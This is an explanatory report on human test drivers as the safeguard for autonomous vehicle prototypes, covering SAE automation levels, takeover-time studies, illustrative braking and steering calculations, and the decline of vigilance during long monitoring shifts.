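# Test drivers as a safeguard for autonomous vehicles: how much control they should keep and whether it works

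## What a test driver does and how driving can be divided between person and software

A test driver is the trained person who sits in the driver's seat of an automated vehicle under development and must prevent harm when the automated driving system fails. Companies also call this person a safety driver, a safety operator or an in-vehicle fallback test driver. The automated driving system ("the software" for short) is the hardware and software that steers, accelerates, brakes and monitors the road. As long as it drives well, the test driver only has to watch.

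### Why companies test unfinished software in traffic

Developers start with simulators and closed tracks, and some regulators require this. Under California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the rules of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, a company may take a vehicle onto public roads only after testing it in controlled conditions. Those conditions must resemble, as closely as practicable, the ones the vehicle will meet in traffic, and the company must have reasonable grounds to think the vehicle is safe in traffic. The state approved the current version of the rules in April 2026, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

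The blog essay *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, from about 2018, explains why these methods are not enough to finish the software. Simulating traffic is easier than simulating what a sensor would detect in it. At the time, the essay rated a realistic simulation of radar as almost impossible and a perfect one of lidar (ranging by laser) as close to impossible. Developers can also record a person driving a car with the full set of sensors, feed the recording to the software and compare its choices with the person's. But this comparison works only for one instant at a time, because once the software would have steered differently, the recording no longer shows what the car would have encountered.

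Trust is another reason, because few people would accept the software without a record on real roads, even if its developer believed it was ready after simulation and track work. Under California's permit rules, the maker of an ordinary passenger car must log at least 50,000 automated miles with test drivers before it may apply to test without them.

*Safety Drivers for Robocars* concedes that this testing puts the public at risk, and compares the test driver to a driving instructor with a second brake pedal. Society lets learners onto the road because they cannot learn enough in a car park. The comparison is only partly apt, because an instructor spends an hour or so beside someone visibly unskilled, while a test driver spends much longer in a car that may drive well for most of the day.

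### The parts of driving, and who does them during a test

The standard vocabulary comes from *J3016* (2021), published by SAE International, an engineers' association that sets many technical standards for vehicles. The document divides the moment-to-moment work of driving, the "dynamic driving task", into six parts. The task does not include choosing the destination and route, which the company usually does before a test.

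| Part of the driving task | What the software does | What the test driver does meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Steers | Keeps hands on or near the wheel |
| Speed | Accelerates and brakes | Stays ready to brake |
| Watching the road | Detects and classifies objects and events, and prepares a response | Watches the same road, and watches the software too |
| Responding to what happens | Carries out the response | Steps in if the response is missing, late or wrong |
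| Choosing manoeuvres | Plans lane changes, turns and overtaking | Judges whether the plan is safe |
| Signalling | Works the lights, indicators and horn | Adds a signal if other road users need one |

Watching is the only part of driving that the test driver and the software both do all the time, and a test driver has more to watch for than an ordinary driver. According to SAE International, the events that someone may need to detect include errors that the automation has not diagnosed. A test driver therefore watches the traffic and also continually compares what the car is doing with what it should be doing.

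According to the *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection* (2019), published by the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, a test driver has two duties, which are to anticipate a failure and to control the vehicle during one. While the software drives, the test driver's sole responsibility is to ensure safe operation. A test driver who has taken over the whole driving task is an ordinary driver again.

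California's legal definition is similar. The test driver sits in the driver's seat, monitors the surroundings, supervises the vehicle and the software, and can take physical control at any time. The same rules require the test driver to obey traffic law whether the person or the software is driving, except where safety requires otherwise, so the test driver has a legal duty to keep even the software's manoeuvres lawful.

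### The SAE levels, and why a test falls between them

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021) sorts driving automation into six levels by the roles of the person and the machine. At Level 0 the person does everything. A Level 1 feature handles either steering or speed and a Level 2 feature handles both, while the driver watches the road and supervises. From Level 3 upwards the software performs the whole driving task, though at Levels 3 and 4 it does so only on the roads and in the weather and other conditions its developer designed it for (the "operational design domain"). Levels 3 and 4 differ in the fallback, the response when the software cannot carry on or the car leaves those conditions. At Level 3 the software prompts a person to take over and can keep driving for at least several seconds afterwards. At Level 4 it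 must manage the fallback alone and bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash. Level 5 works like Level 4 but is not restricted to particular conditions.

The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it intends the product to do, and no test can establish it. A Level 4 prototype therefore stays Level 4 with a test driver on board, and SAE International says it is incorrect to classify such a car as Level 2 merely because someone supervises it on the road. Under California DMV rules, the presence of a person who monitors the vehicle and provides the fallback likewise does not affect whether it counts as an autonomous test vehicle, so a company cannot avoid the testing rules by having a test driver.

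The automation level does not indicate how safe a car is today, and in this respect a test driver's position differs from any car owner's. A Level 2 car is a finished product designed for a driver who supervises. The owner of a Level 3 car does not have to supervise while the feature is on, but must respond when prompted. In a Level 4 test, the developer is aiming for a car that needs no human fallback, but the automatic fallback that will replace the person is one of the things being tested. Until that fallback is shown to work, safety depends on a test driver whom the finished car is designed not to need.

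SAE International allows a Level 4 feature to delay handing over control when a person asks for it, for instance in a tight curve or in a convoy with small gaps. It also allows designs in which no person can take over. Such designs may be safer in a finished product, but in a test car they would defeat the purpose of the test driver, who has to be able to take over at once. The developer must therefore build a way to take over into the prototype, even if the production car may never have one.

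The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium uses different terms for the two roles. A "fallback-ready user" is the person in a Level 3 car who waits for a request to take over, and a "fallback test driver" is a specially trained person who supervises a prototype.

### Supervisory, traded and shared control

"Control" is an ambiguous word, and SAE International deliberately avoids using it to describe who is driving. Its legal meaning can be quite different from its meaning to an engineer. Saying that a driver "does not have control" may also wrongly suggest that the person has lost all authority over the car. The word is useful only if one specifies which part of the driving task is at issue, who performs it, and whose input prevails when the person and the software conflict. Three arrangements matter for test driving.

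In *supervisory control*, the software drives and the person watches, ready to intervene. Some family cars can park themselves this way. The car turns the wheel and works the pedals while the driver checks the mirrors with a foot over the brake.

In *traded control*, the person and the software hand a task back and forth, so only one of them does it at any moment. Cruise control is a familiar example. A driver sets it on an empty motorway, brakes to cancel it when a queue appears, controls the speed with the pedals through the queue, and then switches it back on.

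In *shared control*, the person and the software act on the same task at the same time. For example, a driver may keep both hands on the wheel while lane centring steers the car towards the middle of the lane. If the driver turns the wheel slightly left to pass a cyclist, the motor pulls it back towards the centre. The car's path depends on both forces and on how the designer has weighted them.

A single drive can include all three forms of control. Most of a test shift is supervisory control. Control is traded when the test driver takes the wheel, and if the software reduces its steering gradually, the two briefly share control. The labels describe who is doing what at a given time, so it makes more sense to apply them to particular moments, especially the seconds after something goes wrong, than to a whole test programme.

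### One intervention, from first cue to recovered vehicle

Suppose a test car is travelling at 25 miles an hour along a street with parked vehicles on both sides. The front wheels of a delivery van ahead turn outwards, which is the first cue that the van is about to pull out.

The test driver has to see the van's wheels move and understand what the movement means. The test driver must then decide whether to intervene, a judgement that an ordinary driver never makes, because the software may have detected the van and be about to brake. If the test driver brakes now, the company will not learn whether the software would have braked, but waiting to find out leaves less road in which to stop. Knowing the software well helps with this decision. If it normally begins to slow at about this distance and has not, the test driver can take that as a sign that it may have missed the van.

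The car keeps its speed, so the test driver decides to brake, moves a foot to the pedal and presses it. In this car, pressing the pedal also switches the software off, so the driver must now steer as well, and bring the car to a steady speed in its lane or to a stop. The driver must also check the mirror for traffic behind, because a hard stop that prevents one collision can cause another from the rear. The danger is over only when the car is stable again and the driver is handling the whole driving task.

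Three terms describe what happened. Pressing the brake was an *intervention*, which means any input by the test driver that changes what the vehicle does while the software is driving. It was also a *takeover*, because the person then did all the driving. If the test driver had only nudged the wheel and let the software keep driving, that would have been an intervention but not a takeover. A *disengagement* is the end of automated driving, whether the person or the software ends it. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium avoids the term "disengagement" because people in the industry also use it when a driver switches the software off for a rest break or at the end of a planned test.

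### Requested takeovers and silent failures

Nothing in the car alerted the test driver to the van. This was a *silent failure*, meaning that the software did not detect or report its own failure, so the driver had to notice it without help.

The alternative is a *takeover request*, a signal from the software asking the person to take over. In an example from SAE International, a Level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams comes upon a crash scene it cannot handle and issues a request, and the person drives around the wreckage. Much of the research on handing over control concerns such requests. *Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts* (Blanco, Atwood and colleagues, 2015) studied people using prototype Level 2 and Level 3 cars on test tracks and found that the most effective ways of handing over control included non-visual signals. This finding is useful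 for designing alerts but less useful for situations where the software gives no alert.

When the software issues a takeover request, the test driver knows when to act but still has to understand the situation and respond. In a silent failure, the driver has to notice the problem by watching the road and sensing the car's motion. Often the sign is something that has not happened, such as braking that should have begun by now. Some faults fall between the two cases. If a suspension part breaks and the software does not monitor it, the driver gets no request but can feel the car behave oddly.

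Developers can have the software announce some failures that would otherwise be silent. *Safety Drivers for Robocars* suggests an audible signal whenever the software discards a detection as a "sensor ghost", a reading with no real object behind it, so that the test driver looks up and checks. The signal cannot help with an object that the sensors never registered. A separate collision detector might catch some of those, but according to the essay it would probably give too many false alarms, and test drivers might look away more readily if they counted on a beep.

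In a Level 4 prototype, the test driver matters most during silent failures, which the software doesn't detect, because the driver is then often the only defence. If the software can detect a fault well enough to alert the driver, the developer can often program it to slow down or stop as well, which makes the driver a second line of defence.

### What a test programme has to decide

Anyone who runs or reviews an autonomous vehicle test programme has to decide how much control the test driver should keep. Drivers who keep doing part of the driving have less to catch up on when something fails, but each of their inputs changes the behaviour the company wants to observe. If they only watch, they don't affect the software's driving, but they have to stay alert for a failure that may not happen all day.

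A test programme also has to establish whether the safeguard works, because having someone in the seat does not guarantee that it does. In 2018 a test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a test driver on board. *Safety Drivers for Robocars* suggests that a test driver might miss one in 100, one in 1,000 or one in 100,000 of the incidents in which they need to take over. A bystander could not tell which of these rates a programme had.

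## Working out whether the driver has time to intervene

A test driver can prevent a crash only if the time they need to intervene fits within the *time budget*, which runs from the first sign that they must intervene to the last moment at which intervening can still prevent the crash. An engineer can usually calculate the time budget from the speed, the road layout and the kind of failure. The time the driver needs is harder to determine because it varies between people and, for the same person, from one occasion to the next. A useful answer is therefore the proportion of failures of a given kind that the driver would correct too late.

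### Five steps that use up the time

Intervention time is the sum of five parts:

noticing + understanding + deciding + moving a hand or foot + vehicle response

The driver succeeds if the total time for these steps is less than the time budget. How quickly the driver notices a problem depends mostly on where they are looking. Understanding it takes longer in a busy scene, where several road users may be about to move. When deciding what to do, a test driver must also judge whether to leave the problem to the software. Moving to the brake takes longer if the driver's foot is flat on the floor than if it is held over the pedal. Finally, the brakes must build up force or the tyres must turn the car, which takes time that the driver's skill can't reduce.

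The steps can overlap. A wary driver moves a foot to the brake while still deciding what to do. *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022), a doctoral thesis based on experiments on a test track and on public roads, reports that the order in which people looked up, took the wheel and moved their feet varied between participants.

Most published response times come from studies in which the vehicle asks the driver to take over. The request helps the driver notice the problem sooner and leaves little doubt about whether to intervene. This limits how far a test programme can rely on these figures for silent failures, where the vehicle gives no warning.

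### What the takeover experiments measured

The usual measure is *takeover time*, which runs from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate input. Researchers commonly count an input as deliberate once the driver has turned the steering wheel more than two degrees or pressed the brake pedal more than a tenth of its travel. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, used this definition in a review of 100 articles and found that no single takeover time holds for every situation.

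The broadest collection of figures is a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which covers 129 studies, most of them in driving simulators. According to Liang and colleagues, it contains 520 mean takeover times, which range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and average 2.72 seconds. Because these are means, the slowest individual drivers took longer than 19.79 seconds.

Some of that spread comes from how urgently people had to act. In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, simulator drivers travelling at 120 km/h received a request to take over either 5 or 7 seconds before they would reach an obstacle. They took 2.10 seconds on average with the shorter warning and 2.89 seconds with the longer one. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, tested 26 simulator drivers without time pressure. The drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the system until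 it asked them to resume control in a non-critical situation. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and the readers were slower and more variable. The upper figure shows how long a person may take when there is no urgency, so it doesn't measure how long that person would need in an emergency.

The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) found similar variation in simulator experiments. The 97 participants, who represented the general driving population, were told to take over as soon as they felt ready and safe. Some took longer than the 10 seconds that the rules for automated lane keeping on motorways allow.

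Fewer studies have used real cars. Researchers often use a "Wizard-of-Oz" vehicle, in which a hidden person drives while the participant believes the car is driving itself. Pipkorn used one on public roads with 30 participants, who each received four takeover requests and could otherwise do as they pleased. All of them switched the automation off within 10 seconds. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) review the road experiments to date in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* and report that people responded faster on the road than in simulators, and faster still over repeated rides.

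### What lengthens and shortens the times

In their meta-analysis, Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took longer to take over when using a handheld device, and less time when the situation was urgent or the request combined a visual signal with sound or vibration. They found no consistent effect of age. In one study tabulated by Liang and colleagues, people watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual signal alone and 1.88 seconds when the seat or wheel also vibrated.

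Traffic also affects how long drivers need to take over. In a simulator experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with no second task took over in 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. Talking on the phone added less than 0.4 seconds at any traffic density. In the simulator experiment *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) compared a pedestrian hazard with the scene of a crash, and gave drivers no second task, a conversation or a memory task. The type of hazard affected the takeover more than the second task did. Manoeuvres were longer and more variable with pedestrians than at the static crash scene.

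A test programme in a city can forbid phones and conversation, but it cannot remove the pedestrians and dense traffic that also slow drivers' reactions. Its drivers will therefore be slowest to intervene in the places where the software most needs testing.

Drivers also tend to take longer to take over when they have more warning. In one experiment in the review, drivers got between 3 and 15 seconds of warning. Their mean takeover time was 2.07 seconds with a 3-second warning and 3.47 seconds with an 11-second warning. People use part of any extra time to look around, so a long takeover time doesn't always indicate a poor driver.

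Liang and colleagues note that takeover times are typically right-skewed, meaning that most are similar but a minority are much longer. A designer who plans for the average leaves too little time for these slower takeovers.

### Why a fast first response can be a poor one

Takeover time ends at the driver's first input, when the car has barely begun to change its motion. The driver's next actions determine whether that input helps.

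Steering is particularly difficult after a period of automated driving. Kubota (2016) described in Stanford News a test-track experiment in which 22 drivers repeatedly drove a 15-second course with one lane change, and the car drove itself back to the start each time. After four runs, the researchers changed the steering ratio from 15:1 to 2:1, so that a small movement of the wheel turned the car sharply, imitating the more sensitive steering a driver feels at higher speed. Although the drivers knew about the change and could try out the steering on the straight beforehand, they still steered quite differently, wobbling the wheel as they corrected themselves. When the researchers restored the original ratio, the drivers turned the wheel too little.

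The researchers attribute this to two kinds of learning: a person can know that the steering has changed before their practised arm movements have adjusted, and those movements adjust only with experience. The experiment shows that being alert and forewarned is not enough for precise steering. A test driver who last held the wheel at 20 mph and grabs it at 60 mph faces a milder version of this problem. The experiment does not show that handovers cause crashes, since none of the drivers left the course and the change in steering ratio was drastic.

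Drivers may also choose the wrong action. *What Happens When Autonomous Vehicle Technology Fails?*, a research summary from San José State University, reports that more than three-quarters of participants accelerated and steered instead of braking after the automation cut out. A third of those believed afterwards that they had braked. Half of all participants said they had not seen the visual warning on the central console, although a sound accompanied it.

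A driver can have a hand on the wheel without knowing what is happening outside. In Pipkorn's road experiment, participants looked first at the instrument cluster after 72% of the requests to take over. About 5% of participants switched the automation off without glancing at the road ahead. Participants' attention to the road took 15 seconds to return to the level of ordinary driving. In the experiments for the Department for Transport, people who had been using a phone sometimes took over quickly because they kept using it while they drove.

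A test driver can make a sound decision to take over and still be in a collision. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, by Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, describes a Waymo test car in Mountain View, California, whose software decided to yield to a pedestrian but did not stop. The test driver took over as a precaution. Another car was waiting in front, so the driver could do little except brake, and a vehicle changing lanes behind ran into the test car.

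For these reasons Liang and colleagues argue that a time budget should be longer than the takeover time. They write it as:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is time for checking the surroundings, manoeuvring and steadying the car. In the studies they compared, the budgets that researchers recommended left an average buffer of 6.00 seconds on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Their time budget ends when the car would reach the obstacle, so the buffer also has to cover braking. The time budget for test drivers in this report ends earlier, at the last moment when the driver can still act effectively, so the two kinds of figure are not interchangeable.

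### How far the findings apply to test drivers

A test driver has several advantages over the people in these experiments. The job is to watch the road, so the driver doesn't have to stop reading a newspaper or playing a game before intervening. Training and repetition should help too, since times fell over repeated rides. A test driver also knows that the software is unfinished and will sometimes fail.

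The closest evidence on professionals is limited. Bazilinskyy and colleagues put eight driving assessors, who train examiners for the Dutch licensing authority, in a Wizard-of-Oz car, where a human simulates the automation, in real traffic jams. The assessors were allowed to look away from the road while the system was active, but they generally kept watching and stayed physically ready. However, the rides were short, and the participants sat in the back with a dummy steering wheel and a video view of the road. The experiment suggests that experienced people supervise conscientiously for a while, but it does not show how fast they could correct a fault or whether they would still be watching hours later, after their detection of rare events had declined.

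Silent failures count against these advantages, but much of the literature leaves them out, along with other emergencies. *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, 2026) covers only planned takeovers, where the system can anticipate the problem, such as the end of a motorway. Experiments of this kind have often given drivers 7 seconds to take over, and Mercedes-Benz allows its customers 10. When a car in front brakes suddenly or an obstacle enters the lane, Liang thinks there is so little time that the car needs an automatic fallback. In a test car, the driver has to back up that fallback until it is proven.

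Pipkorn's thesis describes a test-track experiment in which 76 people supervised a highly reliable assisted-driving system for 30 minutes. The car in front then changed lanes, revealing a stationary rubbish bag or inflatable car. The system did not respond or give a warning, and 28% of the drivers hit the object, according to the original analysis by Victor and colleagues in 2018.

The drivers who crashed were looking at the road, and nearly all showed surprise, which suggests that they had seen the object. They told the researchers that they had expected the car to avoid it. They noticed the object but ran out of time while working out what was happening and deciding what to do. Only drivers who reported high trust in the system crashed. Requiring participants to keep their hands on the wheel did not make them steer any sooner, presumably because having their hands in place did not help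 until they had decided to steer.

In another of Pipkorn's experiments, people met the same event after 30 minutes of automated driving, but got a takeover request when they were 18 or 9 seconds from the object. The car in front moved aside about 3 seconds from the object, so they had 15 or 6 seconds to prepare. Nobody crashed. These participants also did not have to supervise and knew that they were in charge once they had switched the automation off, but Pipkorn thinks the request probably explains an important part of the improvement.

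All of these participants were Volvo employees who did not work as test drivers or develop automated driving. A test driver should be less surprised when a prototype fails. But the expectation that misled the participants who crashed came from half an hour of faultless driving, which a good prototype provides every day. The 28% figure therefore can't be used as an estimate for a test fleet, but it shows that a person can watch the road, see the hazard and still act too late. A programme needs its own evidence that its drivers do better.

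### Reaction times in the California records

Early versions of California's annual disengagement report included reaction times for real test drivers. Companies had to state how long the driver took to assume manual control, according to *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019), which analyzed the records for 2015 to 2017. The reported times are short. In 2016 Dixit, Chand and Nair calculated an average of 0.83 seconds and found that reaction times rose with miles driven, which they took as a sign of growing trust. Favarò and colleagues later analyzed 1,143 takeovers at four companies, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculated an overall mean of 1.14 seconds from those data.

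That is less than half the 2.72 seconds found in the meta-analysis. Liang and colleagues regard the gap as a sign that times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. But the gap could equally arise because the California drivers were trained and had the job of watching the road. The way companies measured the times could also explain it, and there are several reasons to think the records make the drivers look faster than they were.

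Banerjee and colleagues describe the reported reaction time as the time the driver took to disengage the software. It doesn't include the time the driver took to detect the problem, which they treat separately. When a failure is silent, detection may take longer than disengagement, and nobody in the car can say exactly when the failure began.

The records also leave out the worst cases, because they include a reaction time only when the driver reacted. If the driver missed a failure and luck prevented a crash, there was no disengagement to report. The average of the recorded times therefore covers only the failures that drivers caught, so it overstates how well they react.

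Many entries also did not involve an emergency. Drivers often disengage as a precaution or because they feel uncomfortable, and a driver who chooses when to take over is not reacting to a surprise. Companies used their own formats and some reported no reaction times, so an outsider cannot reliably separate the calm takeovers from the urgent ones.

Finally, the drivers in the records experienced disengagements at very different rates. According to figures Banerjee and colleagues compiled, Mercedes-Benz reported 1,024 disengagements in 1,739 miles in one reporting period, or one every 1.7 miles. In the following period, Waymo reported 123 in 635,868 miles, or one every 5,170 miles. A driver who intervenes every few minutes is ready for the next failure, so that driver's reaction time is a poor guide to how quickly someone who has waited for weeks would react.

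The California times are best read as a lower limit, because they show how quickly an attentive test driver can act once the need is clear.

### A worked example with a stationary obstacle

The following calculation is illustrative. Its braking rates and intervention times are plausible round figures and do not come from any particular fleet.

A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. Without braking, it would cover that distance in *v*/(2*a*) seconds, so braking must begin at least that long before the car would reach the obstacle.

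Take a test car doing 45 mph, or 20.1 metres per second, towards a stationary lorry. If the software normally brakes at a comfortable 3 m/s², it should begin 3.35 seconds before impact, 67 metres away. Hard braking at 7 m/s² must begin no later than 1.44 seconds before impact, 29 metres away. A driver who waits to see whether the software will brake gets the first sign of failure at 3.35 seconds, when nothing happens. The time budget is the difference:

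3.35 − 1.44 = 1.9 seconds

Suppose that intervention times, including the response of the brakes, follow a lognormal distribution, which has the long upper tail that takeover studies typically find. If the median is 1.2 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithm of the times is 0.4, the mean is 1.3 seconds. That is well within a budget of 1.9 seconds, but the driver would still be too late in about 12% of interventions.

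Lateness is costly. A driver who begins hard braking 0.3 seconds after the last safe moment still hits the lorry at about 20 mph.

The result depends heavily on the assumed median. The 1.2 seconds used here is close to the California average, which excludes the time drivers take to notice a problem. If noticing that the car has not braked adds 0.4 seconds, the median rises to 1.6 seconds and about one intervention in three comes too late. An estimate based on disengagement records can therefore understate the share of late interventions by a factor of nearly three, even if every recorded time is accurate.

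### A steering fault leaves less time

Suppose the software suddenly steers towards the next lane. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a lane 3.6 metres wide has a margin of 0.9 metres on each side. If it accelerates sideways at a constant rate *a*, it crosses a margin *d* in √(2*d*/*a*) seconds. At 2 m/s², which is firm but not unusual, it crosses the 0.9 metres in 0.95 seconds.

If the intervention times from the previous example applied here, 72% of them would be too long. Even that figure is optimistic, because the car is still moving sideways when the driver begins to correct it. If the driver can accelerate the car back at 4 m/s², the correction must take effect within 0.77 seconds to keep the car inside the margin.

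A driver with both hands on the wheel may well react faster than in the braking example, because they can feel the wheel move and have little doubt that something is wrong. Pipkorn also suggests that keeping hands on the wheel may help with lane drifts and incorrect steering, even though it did not help her participants avoid an object ahead. But the driver then has to correct the steering quickly and precisely, and the Stanford drivers performed this kind of movement badly after a change in the steering.

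### Changing the sum

A test programme can change the time budget more easily than it can change human reactions. The table uses the same illustrative distribution of intervention times in every case. In the braking cases the driver can brake at 7 m/s², and in the steering cases the time budget ends when the car crosses the 0.9-metre margin.

| Illustrative case | Time budget | Interventions too late |
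|---|---|---|
| 45 mph, software normally brakes at 3 m/s², driver waits for it | 1.9 s | 12% |
| Same, but driver begins half a second before the normal braking point | 2.4 s | 4% |
| 45 mph, software normally brakes at 2 m/s², driver waits for it | 3.6 s | 0.3% |
| 25 mph, software normally brakes at 3 m/s², driver waits for it | 1.1 s | 62% |
| 25 mph, software normally brakes at 2 m/s², driver waits for it | 2.0 s | 10% |
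| Steering fault, 2 m/s² sideways at once | 0.95 s | 72% |
| Steering fault, sideways acceleration builds up by 1 m/s² each second | 1.75 s | 17% |

Drivers who intervene half a second sooner cut late interventions by two-thirds, but the company will then find out less often what the software would have done. Software that normally brakes gently and early gives drivers even more time, because they can see sooner when it fails to slow down.

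*What Happens When Autonomous Vehicle Technology Fails?* suggests a maximum speed for automated driving wherever a human is the back-up, but in the table the driver who waits has less time to prevent a collision at 25 mph than at 45. At low speed the software can brake later, and the interval between comfortable and hard braking shrinks in proportion to the speed. Some of the resulting collisions would be mild, though.

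Lower speed helps when the driver may respond to a hazard without waiting for the software to act. If a stationary car comes into view 60 metres ahead, beyond a bend, a driver travelling at 45 mph has 1.5 seconds before hard braking must begin, and about a quarter of interventions come too late. At 25 mph the driver has 4.6 seconds, and almost none are too late. Drivers who are told to give the software every chance will spend most of that extra time waiting for it, so a speed limit for test cars needs a matching rule about when to intervene.

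Limits on steering give the driver more time to respond to the faults that otherwise leave the least. If the car's hardware stops sideways acceleration from rising by more than 1 m/s² each second, the car takes 1.75 seconds to cross the margin instead of 0.95. Such a limit must work independently of the software under test, or the same fault could cause the bad steering and disable the limit. The limit also slows any swerve the software makes to avoid a collision, so a programme has to set it to suit the speed and the road.

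A test driver can reasonably act as the safeguard against failures that develop over several seconds and that braking can correct, such as failing to slow for a queue that has long been in view, approaching a red light too fast or drifting gradually out of the lane. The driver needs permission to step in while the software could still correct the failure itself. A sudden swerve beside another vehicle, or a pedestrian who appears a second before impact, leaves too little time for most people, however well trained. Hard braking without cause is also difficult for the driver to correct in time, because the car behind may hit the test car before the driver can cancel the braking. For these failures, the developer has to restrict what the software can command, add an independent emergency system or keep the car away from places where such a failure could kill someone.

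## How attention declines when a person only watches

A driver who is watching the road may have time to correct a failure, but a test driver has to keep watching for hours while the software drives. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the 1940s and have found that people quickly get worse at it.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airmen on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but the longer they watched, the more often they missed the submarines' blips. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter on the demands facing tank crews, describes the experiments he published in 1948.

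Mackworth's participants watched a pointer move round a clock-like dial in regular steps and reported when it took a double step. According to Gizmodo, this happened about 12 times every half-hour, and a session usually lasted two hours. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first 30 minutes and then declined more gradually.

The longer people watch for rare events, the fewer they detect and the more slowly they respond. Many experiments have confirmed this decline, called the *vigilance decrement*. In most of them, the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. In very demanding tasks, it could begin within the first few minutes.

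Even fresh observers miss many signals. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, includes results from three laboratories in which participants detected roughly 67% to 85% of the signals at the start and about 50% to 75% at the end.

Mackworth also found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive made no difference. Telling test drivers to concentrate harder therefore does little good.

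### A 40-minute simulated drive

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton looked for the same decline in automated driving in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018). Participants sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watched for hazards that the automation would not detect. The hazards were cars stopped at junctions with their front ends sticking out into the participant's lane. Participants had to tell these apart from cars that had stopped safely.

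Participants' hazard detection rate fell steeply during the drive, and they took longer to respond to the hazards they did detect. They rated the work as demanding and stressful and had trouble staying engaged.

The same researchers repeated the experiment with 60 students and varied its difficulty. The simulated car travelled at 60 mph along a straight country road in fog. A stopped car came into view every two or four seconds and disappeared after a third of a second. About one in 19 stuck out 38 centimetres into the lane, and participants had to press a button on the steering wheel when they saw one that did. From the first ten minutes to the last, correct detections fell by 6% in the easiest version and 20% in the hardest. Most of the decline came between the first ten minutes and the second.

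Participants rated mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration above the midpoint of the workload scale, and their distress rose in every version. But these ratings did not differ reliably between the easy and hard versions, even though detection did. The researchers suggest that drivers may not notice when harder monitoring is impairing them. If so, a test driver's report of feeling fine is weak evidence that they are still monitoring well.

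Manual driving also requires vigilance, so some decline would occur without automation. Greenlee, Delucia and Newton (2024) found that vigilance declined more during automated driving than during manual driving (*Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*).

The percentages do not apply to a test fleet. A real hazard often stays in view for several seconds, and people detect longer signals more reliably. But the students met a dangerous car about once a minute, while a test driver may wait days for a dangerous failure, and people detect rare signals less accurately.

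### Three reasons for missing more failures

A driver who catches fewer failures late in a shift may have become worse at recognising them, more reluctant to act, or inattentive. Since the early 1960s, vigilance researchers have used signal detection theory to separate the first two. They start from the hit rate *H*, the share of real signals that a person reports, and the false-alarm rate *F*, the share of harmless events that the person reports by mistake. From these they calculate:

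*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. *Sensitivity*, or *d′*, measures how well the person can tell real signals from harmless events. The *threshold*, or *c*, measures how much evidence the person needs before responding.

In a hypothetical example, a test driver catches 90% of failures at the start of a shift and intervenes needlessly in 5% of harmless events. Later, the driver catches only 75% of failures.

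| State of the driver | Failures caught | Needless interventions | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the shift | 90% | 5% | 2.93 | 0.18 |
| More reluctant to act | 75% | 1.2% | 2.93 | 0.79 |
| Worse at telling failures from harmless events | 75% | 15% | 1.71 | 0.18 |
| Attention elsewhere for a sixth of the time | 75% | 4.2% | 2.41 | 0.53 |

The driver misses the same share of failures in all three later states but intervenes needlessly at very different rates, so a programme that records only missed failures cannot distinguish these states.

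Researchers have disagreed about the main cause since they began using the theory. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that people raise their threshold during a watch, while Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. Some early researchers proposed that the cause depends on how fast events arrive, with reluctance to respond dominating in slow tasks and lost sensitivity mattering more in fast ones. *The vigilance decrement* questions many of the reported losses of sensitivity, partly because people may have stopped paying attention for a while. In the last row of the table, such lapses lower the calculated sensitivity even though the driver is as perceptive as ever when paying attention.

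Growing reluctance can be a reasonable response to reliable software. In signal detection theory, an ideal observer acts when the evidence is more likely under a real failure than under normal operation by at least this factor:

(harmless events ÷ dangerous failures) × (cost of a needless intervention ÷ cost of a missed failure)

As the software improves, the first ratio grows, so the driver needs stronger evidence before acting. A company that criticises drivers for needless takeovers increases the second ratio and makes them even more reluctant to act. The company can offset some of the effect of better software by accepting needless takeovers as a normal part of testing.

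### Exhausted or bored

Psychologists also disagree about why a long watch has these effects. On the *resource depletion* account, watching is hard mental work that uses up attention faster than it recovers. The remedy is to reduce the load, for example with breaks, shorter watches or simpler routes. On the *underload* account, watching is so monotonous that the mind wanders, and the remedy is to give the driver more driving-related tasks.

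Greenlee and his co-authors designed their experiment with the 60 students to test whether boredom or overload was the cause. Participants detected fewer hazards when stopped cars appeared twice as often, or when they could not predict which side of the road the next one would be on. A busier task should have helped if boredom were the problem, so the researchers concluded that overload was the more likely cause.

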